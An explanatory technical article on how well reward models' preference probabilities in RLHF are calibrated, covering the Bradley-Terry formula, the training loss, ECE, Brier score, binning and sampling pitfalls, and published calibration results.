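# Calibration and Uncertainty of Reward Model Preference Predictions

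## What does a reward model's preference probability mean?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers train it on human comparisons ("this answer is better than that one") and then use its scores to improve a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The difference between two responses' scores implies a probability that a person who sees both will pick the first. A reward model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often people actually pick each response. For example, among pairs where it gives one response an 80% chance of being picked, people pick that response about 80% of the time.

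### From comparisons to a policy

The comparisons mostly come from paid annotators, whose task has varied. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, annotators picked the best of four responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022), contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers converse with a model and choose between two candidate replies at every turn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also lists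 AI feedback and automatic verifiers as sources.

Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model by replacing the final layer, which produces words, with a small layer that outputs one number. Training then adjusts the network so that the chosen response in each pair tends to score above the rejected one.

The language model that developers want to improve is the policy. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n: sample n responses to a prompt, score them all, and keep the highest. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they measure the movement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, sample responses from the policy, take for each one the logarithm of its probability under the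 policy divided by its probability under the starting model, and average. The result is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favours text that the starting model would rarely have produced. For a response y to a prompt x, the reward becomes

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π the policy, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. The second reason concedes that the scores are reliable only in familiar territory; push them too high and real quality stops improving, a failure known as over-optimisation. The penalty can be very light in practice. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001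 while the divergence typically stayed below 100, so it took less than 0.1 off the score.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

The step from scores to probabilities rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that item A beats item B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how this becomes the form in common use. Write each strength as the exponential of a score r, and the formula turns into

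P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. With a margin of 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73%. With a margin of 2, exp(−2) is about 0.14, and the probability is about 88%.

| Margin | Implied preference probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
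| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 to 1 |

Each extra point of margin multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Bai and colleagues equate one point of margin with about 174 points on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings.

The probability depends only on the margin. Suppose two responses to a prompt score 4 and 3. If we add 10 to the score of every response to that prompt, these two score 14 and 13, but the margin is still 1 and the probability is still 73%. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, states formally that two reward functions that differ only by some function of the prompt give the same preference probabilities and lead to the same best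 policy under the KL penalty.

A score of 4 therefore does not correspond to a probability by itself. Comparing scores across prompts doesn't give a meaningful probability either, because the comparison data don't determine the offset between prompts. Usage in the field is loose. Lambert's textbook at one point describes the output as the probability that an input is "of high quality", which makes sense only relative to another response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is stricter and concludes that getting a confidence level for a single response, for example to decide which model should handle a request, requires a separate calibration step.

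Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so developers use the constant to set a convenient zero point. OpenAI shifted the InstructGPT reward model's scores so that responses written by its annotators averaged zero. Multiplying the scores does change the probabilities. For example, doubling every score turns 73% into 88%. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* normalised the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and rescaling the variance changes the implied probabilities.

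### Why training should produce true probabilities, and what gets in the way

For each pair in the data, the training loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response's reward is 2 higher than the rejected response's, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes training with this loss as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss remains standard in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward-model uncertainty.

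The average loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the true preference rate. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B and the model gives A the probability p. The average loss is then −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.76 at p = 0.9, and lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61. The same holds for any true rate. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. The squared error behind the Brier score, another common measure of probability forecasts, is also one. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing the loss therefore recovers the true preference rate. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, state the corresponding theorem for a simple case with a fixed set of options. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted scores converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons goes to infinity.

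With finite data, the fitted probability can be far too confident, as a small example from the same authors shows. Three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. The true probability that the first beats the third is 73%, but with a single comparison, the loss keeps falling as the margin in favour of the winner grows. The fitted margin therefore goes to infinity and the implied probability to 100%, with a 27% chance that the wrong response is favoured. A neural network shares its parameters across many responses, so one comparison cannot send one score to infinity in isolation. Training still favours larger margins, though, and a network large enough to memorise its training pairs will drift towards overconfidence.

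Repeated passes over the data make memorisation easier. When OpenAI shuffled all the InstructGPT comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. Grouping all the pairs from one prompt into a single training step stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy and loss on held-out data. More recently, *Command A* (2025), a technical report from Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in reward-model performance on a second pass. According to Lambert's textbook, training for one pass is the most common practice.

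More data will not help if the model has the wrong form. Under Bradley-Terry, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. People's preferences may not follow this rule, for example because they judge A against B on accuracy but A against C on tone. In that case, no set of scores can reproduce all three rates.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a restricted model can also be miscalibrated even when it minimizes a proper loss. Their example has a single input and two equally common classes, one spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, where the ranges overlap, and 1 above 1. A logistic curve cannot take that shape, so even the best-fitting one gives the wrong probability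 almost everywhere. They also prove that a predictor is close to calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment of its output probabilities would lower the loss much, and they suggest that large, well-trained neural networks tend to meet this condition. This reassurance applies only partly to reward models, because their margin must be a difference between two scores. Multiplying the margin by a constant preserves that form, but an arbitrary correction generally does not.

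A proper scoring rule recovers the preference rates in the labels, which match the true rates of human preference only if the labels are a fair sample of it. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers how strongly they preferred a response and dropped every comparison with the weakest available strength, including ties. A model trained on the remaining comparisons learns the rate among people with a clear preference, which is likely to be too extreme for unfiltered pairs. Cohere trained on soft labels, which are target probabilities rather than just the winner, and assigned 0.999 to its most trusted comparisons. The loss on such a pair is lowest at a reward margin of 6.9, regardless of what share of people would agree.

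### Accuracy and calibration

A reward model can rank responses well and still give poor probabilities. For example, a model that puts a margin of 1.1 between the two responses in every pair, which implies a 75% probability, is calibrated if it picks the human favourite in 75% of pairs. Multiplying all its scores by four preserves the order of the responses, so its accuracy stays at 75%, but the margins grow to 4.4 and the implied probability rises to nearly 99%. The expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gap between predicted and observed rates, rises from zero to about 24 percentage points. Conversely, a model that gives every pair 50% is perfectly calibrated if the order within each pair is random, but it is useless for choosing between responses.

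How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-n keeps the same response under both models, because it uses only the ranking. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, making the scores four times as large has the same effect as making the penalty one quarter as strong. Calibration also lets developers check the reward against human preferences. Bai and colleagues argue that if the scores are calibrated, a given gain in reward predicts how often people will prefer the new policy to the old one, at least for responses like those in the training data.

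### Two meanings of agreement

"Matches human agreement" is ambiguous. Suppose a reward model gives 70% to the first response in each of 100 pairs, one annotator judges each pair, and the first response wins 70 times. The model is calibrated, but two different situations could produce this result. Perhaps 70% of people prefer the first response in every pair, or perhaps everyone prefers it in 70 of the pairs and nobody does in the other 30. The model is correct on average in both cases, but only in the first is it correct about the human split, the share of people on each side of a given pair. With one judgement per pair, the two cases look the same.

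Taking a majority vote among several annotators makes the problem worse. In the first case, the majority favours the first response every time, so a model that correctly reports 70% appears underconfident and one that reports 100% appears perfect. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) makes this objection for text classifiers and proposes comparing the predicted probabilities with the full distribution of human judgements on each item. This requires many annotations per item, and the paper acknowledges that a single distribution covering all annotators is still a simplification.

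The InstructGPT figures illustrate the ambiguity. The annotators who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If annotators judge independently, that rate is equally consistent with every pair splitting about 84 to 16 and with 45% of pairs being unanimous while the rest split evenly. A perfect predictor would match an individual annotator's choice 84% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. OpenAI's reward models matched the annotators whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, so they could be well below the best possible accuracy or close to it.

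### Two kinds of uncertainty

A probability near one half can reflect disagreement among people or the model's limited knowledge. Disagreement creates aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not remove. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates this type with a fair coin. Even someone who knows for certain that the coin is fair cannot predict the next toss. Limited knowledge creates epistemic uncertainty, which more evidence would reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) uses the example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put the chances at fifty-fifty, but could find the answer in a dictionary.

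For reward models, a pair on which people split evenly is like the coin, and a pair unlike anything in the training data is like the Swahili word. The boundary between the two cases depends on what the model takes into account. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that even a coin toss would be more predictable given full knowledge of the coin's physical state. Similarly, an even split between annotators may turn out to be predictable once we know which of them are experts.

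*RewardUQ* gives the standard calculation for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, using several reward models that are all plausible given the data. The variance of their probabilities measures the epistemic part, and the average of p(1 − p) across them measures the aleatoric part. If two such models both predict 50%, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average prediction is still 50% and the total uncertainty is still 0.25, but the epistemic part is 0.16 and the aleatoric part is 0.09. A margin of zero from a single reward model doesn't show which case applies.

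## How is calibration measured?

Researchers measure calibration by grouping many pairs with similar predictions and checking how often people picked the response the model scored higher. A single comparison cannot show whether a prediction of 70% was right, because the person either picks the response or doesn't.

### Reliability diagrams

The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which machine learning adopted from weather forecasting. To draw one for a reward model, researchers compute the model's margin on each pair in a set held out from training and convert it to a probability. They then sort the pairs by probability into bins, often ten of equal width between 0 and 1. For each bin, they plot the average predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the share of pairs in which people made the predicted choice on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated,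 the points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise.

Suppose we have 1,000 pairs with one human choice each and, for simplicity, margins of only three sizes, about 0.2, 1.1 and 2.9. These give the higher-scoring response a probability of 55%, 75% and 95%, respectively.

| Predicted | Pairs | People agreed | Gap | Share of pairs × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 400 | 208 (52%) | 0.03 | 0.012 |
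| 0.75 | 400 | 280 (70%) | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 0.15 | 0.030 |

All three points lie below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident, and the gap is widest where its confidence is highest.

### Why each pair goes in twice

Preference datasets usually list the preferred response first, under a heading such as "chosen", and the rejected response second. Binning the predicted probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one gives a misleading measure of calibration, because people preferred the chosen response in every pair. The observed rate is therefore 100% in every bin, no matter how good the model is. In the example above, the average gap would be about 0.41 instead of 0.06. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) points out that only a model that is always right and always certain could bring this gap to zero.

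Their solution is to enter each pair in both orders. If the chosen response has a probability of 75%, the pair goes in once at 75% with the outcome "preferred" and once at 25% with the outcome "not preferred". *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) uses an older alternative, which bins each pair by the probability of the predicted winner. That probability is never below 50%, and the observed rate is the model's accuracy in the bin. The table above uses this method. Entering the same pairs in both orders adds three mirror-image points at 45%, 25% and 5%, with observed rates of 48%, 30% and 20%. Each gap then appears twice with half the weight, so the average gap is unchanged.

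Shen and colleagues describe the two methods as equivalent, which is true as long as no bin straddles 50%. With an odd number of bins, such as the commonly used 15, the middle bin contains both copies of every nearly tied pair. The average prediction and the observed rate in that bin are then both exactly 50%, which hides any error the model makes on those pairs. An even number of bins avoids this problem.

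*RewardUQ* also doubles its evaluation set, so its diagram looks the same after a half-turn about its centre. According to the paper, an overconfident model produces a curve flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right, while an underconfident model produces an S-shape. Some published diagrams cover only half of the range. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which learns rewards for simulated control tasks, attributes this in its own diagrams to always listing the preferred item second.

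Doubling the set to 2,000 entries adds no information because the entries still come from 1,000 human choices, so any margin of error has to be based on a sample size of 1,000.

### Expected calibration error

ECE condenses the diagram into one number. For N predictions in total, with n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |observed rate in b − average prediction in b|

For the 1,000 pairs, this is 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.062, so the predictions are off by about six percentage points on average.

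The absolute value discards the direction of the error, so a model that is underconfident by the same amounts also has an ECE of 0.062. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows how to split the ECE into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. *RewardUQ* adapts the formula to check the upper and lower limits that some reward models put around their probabilities.

### Log loss and the Brier score

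Two other common measures don't use bins. Log loss is the training loss computed on held-out pairs. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the response the person picked. The Brier score, introduced in a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability the model gave to a response and y is 1 if the person picked that response and 0 if not. If the model gives a response 95%, the pair adds 0.05 to the log loss total and 0.0025 to the Brier total when the person picks that response, or 3.0 and 0.90 when the person picks the other one. A wrong prediction at 99.9% adds 6.9 to the log loss total but less than 1 to the Brier total, because log loss has no upper limit and a single pair can add at most 1 to the Brier total.

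For the worked example, log loss is 0.653 and the Brier score is 0.222. These figures mean little by themselves because neither measure is zero for a calibrated model. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of models that score steps of reasoning, lists this as a drawback of the Brier score. Both measures combine calibration with how well the predictions separate easy pairs from close ones.

The calibration part of the loss is the amount by which the loss falls when the predicted probabilities are corrected. Replacing 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 with the observed rates of 0.52, 0.70 and 0.80 lowers log loss from 0.653 to 0.621 and the Brier score from 0.222 to 0.216. The reductions of 0.031 and 0.006 are the calibration errors under these two measures.

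Weather forecasters take the Brier score apart further:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each bin's prediction and its observed rate, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's observed rate and the overall rate. It is high when the model sorts pairs into groups with very different outcomes. Uncertainty is the overall rate times one minus the overall rate. When every pair appears in both orders, the overall rate is 50%, so uncertainty is 0.25. In the worked example, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.006 − 0.034 + 0.25 = 0.222. This decomposition is exact here because all predictions within a bin are equal. When they vary, it needs small correction terms.

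Forecasters call the last term irreducible because no forecast can change it. For symmetrised preference pairs it is always 0.25, however much people disagree, so it does not estimate aleatoric uncertainty. A model that predicted every choice correctly and with certainty would have a resolution of 0.25 and a Brier score of zero.

The number of annotators per pair also affects the Brier score. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that squared error measured against the votes of a few annotators exceeds the error against the whole population by a constant, even for a perfect predictor. On a pair that splits people 70 to 30, the constant is 0.7 × 0.3 divided by the number of annotators, or 0.21 with one annotator and 0.05 with four. Because the constant is the same for every model on a given dataset, it doesn't change their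 rankings there, but Brier scores aren't directly comparable between datasets with different numbers of annotators.

The measures also weight confident mistakes differently. In the worked example, the 200 pairs at 95% account for 48% of the ECE, 77% of the reliability term and almost 90% of the calibration part of log loss. A developer who worries mainly about a few very overconfident predictions will learn more from log loss than from ECE.

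### Perfect calibration without information

The model that gives every pair 50%, which is calibrated but useless, shows how the measures differ.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.062 | 0.222 | 0.653 |
| Worked example, corrected | 0 | 0.216 | 0.621 |
| 50% for every pair | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The constant model has a better ECE than the original model, which picks the human favourite 65% of the time. However, the constant model has zero resolution and the worst Brier score and log loss. *JUCAL* (2026), which calibrates ensembles of classifiers, attributes this difference between the metrics to log loss and the Brier score being proper scoring rules, while ECE is not. In its experiments, one rival method came second overall but was among the worst on ECE.

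ECE can also fall when the training data get worse. Shen and colleagues randomly flipped 30% of the labels in a preference dataset, and the reward model's ECE on a separate benchmark fell from 0.183 to 0.086 because the noise had pushed its probabilities towards 50%. The model still kept more than 90% of its best accuracy on held-out pairs from the preference dataset. The lower ECE probably reflects a correction of earlier overconfidence, but a loss of information can also lower ECE, so it needs to be reported with accuracy, a Brier score or log loss.

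### The number and width of bins

Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a bin from 0.7 to 0.8 holds 100 pairs predicted at 0.71 and 100 predicted at 0.79, and people agree with the model on 77% of the first group and 73% of the second. Every prediction is off by six points, and the model ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Yet the bin's average prediction and observed rate are both 75%, so it contributes nothing to the ECE. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports this problem with image classifiers, most of whose predictions fell into one or two of the 15 bins.

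Equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions, are an alternative to equal-width bins. The choice of bins can affect the measured ECE as much as the choice of model does. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), language models answered exam questions and rated their own confidence from 0 to 100. For the same answers and ratings, the two kinds of bin gave ECEs up to 0.037 apart. The gap was larger because the ratings clustered on a few values. Reward model scores are continuous and don't cluster in that way, but *RewardUQ* found that the probabilities of smaller reward models crowd around 50%. Equal-width bins then put most pairs in the middle bins and very few in the bins for confident predictions.

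### Sampling noise

Small bins produce gaps between predicted and observed agreement by chance. In the worked example, people agreed with 80% of the 200 most confident predictions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 86%, so the overconfidence there is real. For the 400 pairs predicted at 55%, observed agreement was 52%, with an interval from 47% to 57%. That interval includes 55%, so the gap could be noise, but it still adds 0.012 to the ECE.

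Noise pushes ECE up because the formula takes absolute values, so a bin that is too high by chance and another that is too low both add to the total. If the worked example's model were perfectly calibrated, its ECE on 1,000 pairs would still average about 0.017. On 100 pairs the average would be about 0.05, close to the 0.062 of the overconfident model.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores followed the distribution of a real image classifier's. They drew 200 examples at a time and sorted them into 15 equal-width bins. Across a million repetitions, the measured error was consistently large, although the true error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so it makes well and poorly calibrated models look more alike. They also found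 that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and that equal-mass bins gave estimates closer to the true error than equal-width bins did.

The bias can lead people to choose the wrong correction method. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues compared which of three correction methods scored best under each calibration measure. The best method under standard ECE matched the best under their most careful estimate for three classifiers, while a version of ECE they designed gave a match for seven. Their version uses equal-mass bins and adds bins until the observed rates no longer rise steadily from one bin to the next. They also recommend estimating the noise in each bin and subtracting it. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a confidence interval for a variant of ECE that squares the gaps, so that readers can see how much of a reported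 value might be chance.

Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error without bins. They fit a correction to one part of the test data and measure how much it reduces a specially designed loss on the rest. If no correction helps, the estimate is close to zero. A poor correction recovers only part of the error, so on average the estimate can't exceed the true value, whereas the usual estimates tend to be too high. In tests on data with a known calibration error, their method was among the most accurate of 17. However, few published calibration figures for reward models use any of these refinements, and an ECE of 0.02 on a few hundred pairs is weak evidence of miscalibration.

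### Errors that cancel between domains

Even with a large sample and good bins, errors on different kinds of data can cancel out in the ECE. Suppose a reward model gives 75% to its preferred response in 500 pairs of programming answers and 500 pairs of short stories. People agree with 90% of its choices on the code and 60% on the stories, which averages to 75%. The ECE is therefore zero, although the model is 15 points underconfident about code and 15 points overconfident about stories. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which a 30% forecast of rain can be right over the year even if it rains on 20% of such days in one season and 40% in another.

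The pooled figure is misleading for a developer who trains a policy on both kinds of prompt. Relative to the strength of people's preferences, the margins are too large on stories and too small on code, so a story that scores slightly higher earns too much reward. The KL penalty is equally strong for both, so changing it can't correct the imbalance.

Computing ECE separately for each domain exposes errors that cancel out when domains are pooled. *RewardUQ* does this for the four categories of RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, and then averages the results. Errors can still cancel within a category, for instance between short and long responses, but each further division leaves fewer pairs per bin and makes the estimates noisier. No division is fine enough to rule out cancellation, because each pair usually has only one human choice.

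### Missing ties

Test sets often leave out the pairs on which people had no clear preference. Shen and colleagues removed ties from one of their four datasets, and Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences from theirs. Excluding these pairs changes the observed rates and therefore the measured calibration.

Removing pairs of nearly equal responses from a test set can distort measured calibration. Suppose a model gives its preferred response a 75% chance in each of 400 pairs, and people agree with it on 300. The model is calibrated on this set. In 100 of the pairs, the two responses are nearly equal and people's choices split evenly. If those 100 are removed, people agree with the model on 250 of the remaining 300, or 83%, so it looks underconfident by eight points. A model that predicted 83% for every pair would look calibrated on the filtered set but be overconfident on the full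 set. This second case is more worrying because a policy in training often produces pairs of similar quality, the kind that the filter removes.

### Labels that record correctness

Some benchmarks label which answer is correct instead of recording human choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) computes ECE on RewardBench against labels that GPT-4o and human checkers verified. Thies and colleagues use RewardBench 2, where each prompt comes with four responses, one of them correct. They leave out the benchmark's "Ties" category, in which several answers are correct. They convert the four scores into four probabilities of being the best response and pool all the probabilities into ten bins. The baseline also differs, because a model that gives each of the four responses 25% has an ECE of zero, so their values are not on the same scale as an ECE for pairs.

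Correctness and human preference can differ widely. If 70% of people prefer a correct but terse maths solution to a wrong one that reads well, a reward model calibrated to people should give the correct solution a probability of 70%. The benchmark always labels the correct solution as preferred, so across many such problems the observed rate is 100% and the model appears underconfident by 30 points. A model that gives the correct solution 99% would look almost perfectly calibrated, although it would overstate how many people agree. A developer may well want the second model for mathematics. But where people and answer keys differ, no reward model can be calibrated to both, and a low ECE on verified answers is not evidence that the probabilities match human choices.

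## Are reward models calibrated on data like their training data?

Reward models trained on human choices have usually been calibrated to within a few percentage points on new pairs from the same source as their training data. Mixing several datasets has produced larger errors. Many recent measurements use answer keys or AI-checked labels, so they are weaker evidence about human choices.

### Early calibration curves

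In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on crowdworkers' choices between chatbot replies. To study calibration, they held out 35% of the data instead of their usual 5%, so that each plotted point was based on more pairs. They then plotted how often crowdworkers had picked the higher-scoring reply against the difference between the two replies' scores, and compared this with the logistic curve. Models trained and tested only on helpfulness data followed the logistic curve very closely, while those trained and tested on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

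Each label was a single crowdworker's choice, and the team had excluded the weakest preferences, which were near-ties. Including them in the test set would probably make the helpfulness models look overconfident, and might remove the slight underconfidence on the mixture.

Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, and fell further as they raised the threshold. They suggest this happens because good replies are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. Similar scores would lower accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated model. For example, if accuracy drops from 75% to 65% and the average implied probability drops by the same amount, calibration hasn't changed. The model becomes overconfident only if its margins stay large while its accuracy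 falls, and testing for this would require a separate calibration curve for high-scoring pairs. These pairs matter because training pushes the policy towards high-scoring replies.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) plotted similar curves for summaries of Reddit posts, again using human labels. The models had 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the full training set contained 92,858 comparisons. The models were well calibrated overall, and calibration improved with model size and the amount of training data.

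However, these models picked the human favourite in only 61%, 62% and 65% of test pairs, from the smallest model to the largest. A calibrated model with 62% accuracy gives its predicted favourites an average probability of 62%, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.5. The curves are therefore good evidence that small-margin predictions were well calibrated, but weaker evidence about margins of 3 or 5.

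### Five datasets, separately and mixed

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, measured ECE on five sets of human comparisons. Two were the helpfulness and harmlessness data from Bai and colleagues. The other three compared OpenAssistant chat replies, answers from WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing model, and summaries. For each base model, they trained one reward model per dataset and tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset. They also trained a single reward model on all five datasets and tested it on each. The table shows averages over the five test sets.

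| Base model | ECE, separate | ECE, mixed | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.036 | 0.054 | 65.5% | 62.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.034 | 0.046 | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.033 | 0.057 | 69.3% | 70.1% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.028 | 0.056 | 71.5% | 70.9% |

Before preference training, the same base models had ECEs between 0.12 and 0.15 and picked the response humans preferred only about half the time.

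The separately trained models may be even better calibrated than the table suggests. Each test set contains 901 to 2,352 pairs. If the predictions fall into three to five bins, sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an average ECE of about 0.02 on sets of these sizes. Noise could therefore account for more than half of the separate models' error. It is less likely to explain the mixed models' errors of 0.046 to 0.057.

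Accuracy does not reflect this difference. With LLaMA2-7B, mixing the datasets raised accuracy by almost one percentage point but also raised ECE by more than two.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher errors to "over-rewarding", or margins that are too large. In their account, a reward model learns a preference shared by all the datasets plus a drift specific to each one, and the training loss enlarges both. To limit the drift, they reweight the datasets within each training batch. This lowered the mixed models' ECE for all four base models. ECE fell from 0.057 to 0.046 with LLaMA2-7B, but only from 0.056 to 0.050 with LLaMA2-13B.

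The margins may not have been too large, though. ECE doesn't show the direction of an error, and Bai and colleagues found slight underconfidence in their own mixture. The margins that Zeng and colleagues report are also hard to reconcile with their ECEs. For the LLaMA2-7B model trained on helpfulness alone, they count 223 unusually large positive margins on the helpfulness test set, with an average of about 1.1, which corresponds to a probability of only 75%. Most of the model's margins must be smaller than these outliers, and its accuracy is 73%, so it should be clearly underconfident, but its reported ECE is 0.008.

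### Measurements on current models

Bradley-Terry reward models remain the default, according to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), but some developers now use generative reward models, which are language models that assess responses by writing text. DeepSeek-V4 acts as its own reward model and follows a written rubric. Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks the candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

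Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of the scalar Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, whose labels mark correct answers. Better-calibrated models tended to score higher on the benchmark. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that in the last two categories a small mistake can make a whole answer wrong, so a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness.

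Some of this correlation may be simple arithmetic. Suppose two models both give their top choice an average probability of 90%, but one is right 70% of the time and the other 85%. The models are equally confident on average, so the second has a smaller calibration gap only because it is right more often.

The same issue affects the results in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*. This paper replaces the single score with a probability for each whole-number score from 1 to 9. The chance that response A beats response B is then the chance that A's score is higher. The best variant also trains on labels that rate each response as good, normal or bad. All three models in the calibration test on RewardBench have 32 billion parameters:

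| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (Qwen-2.5-32B) | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Ordinal model | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Ordinal model with quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

These ECEs measure calibration on three quality tiers (bad, normal and good), not on preference probabilities. The researchers grouped the nine scores into these tiers and compared the predictions with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. This test favours the best variant, which was trained on the same tiers, mostly with ratings from GPT-4o. That variant was slightly worse than the plain ordinal model at picking the better of two responses on RewardBench (88.9% against 91.3%). The baseline also appears to be the original language model before any reward training. The table therefore doesn't show that an ordinal model is better calibrated than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data.

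ECE could have dropped from 26.7% to 5.2% without the probabilities becoming less extreme. If all the miscalibration was overconfidence, average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or about 96% for the baseline, 92% for the ordinal model and 96% for the best variant. The best variant would then have been as confident as the baseline but right much more often.

Language models that judge pairs without special training are often much more confident than they are accurate (*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares the probability a judge assigns to its answer token with the probability it states when asked, using 490 pairs. When the token probability for response A was above 80%, it averaged 98%, but A won only 61% of the time. When the stated probability was above 80%, it averaged 88%, and A won 76% of the time.

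Averaged over five bins, the error was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. This average weights every bin equally, regardless of how many pairs it contains, so it isn't comparable with an ECE. The paper attributes the difference to token probabilities reflecting the model's confidence after it has committed to an answer format. Unlike scalar reward models, an off-the-shelf judge has also had no training that pushes its answer probabilities towards the rates at which people choose each response.

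### Why margins can grow without limit

Overconfidence can also arise in a scalar model trained with the standard loss, because only disagreement between labels limits the margin. If a share q of the labels favours one response, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(q / (1 − q)), which is 2.2 if 90% of the labels agree and 4.6 if 99% do. If all of them agree, a larger margin always lowers the loss.

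The same is true of a whole dataset. Once a model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all of its scores lowers the loss on every pair, and doubling them again lowers it further, so no finite set of scores minimizes the loss.

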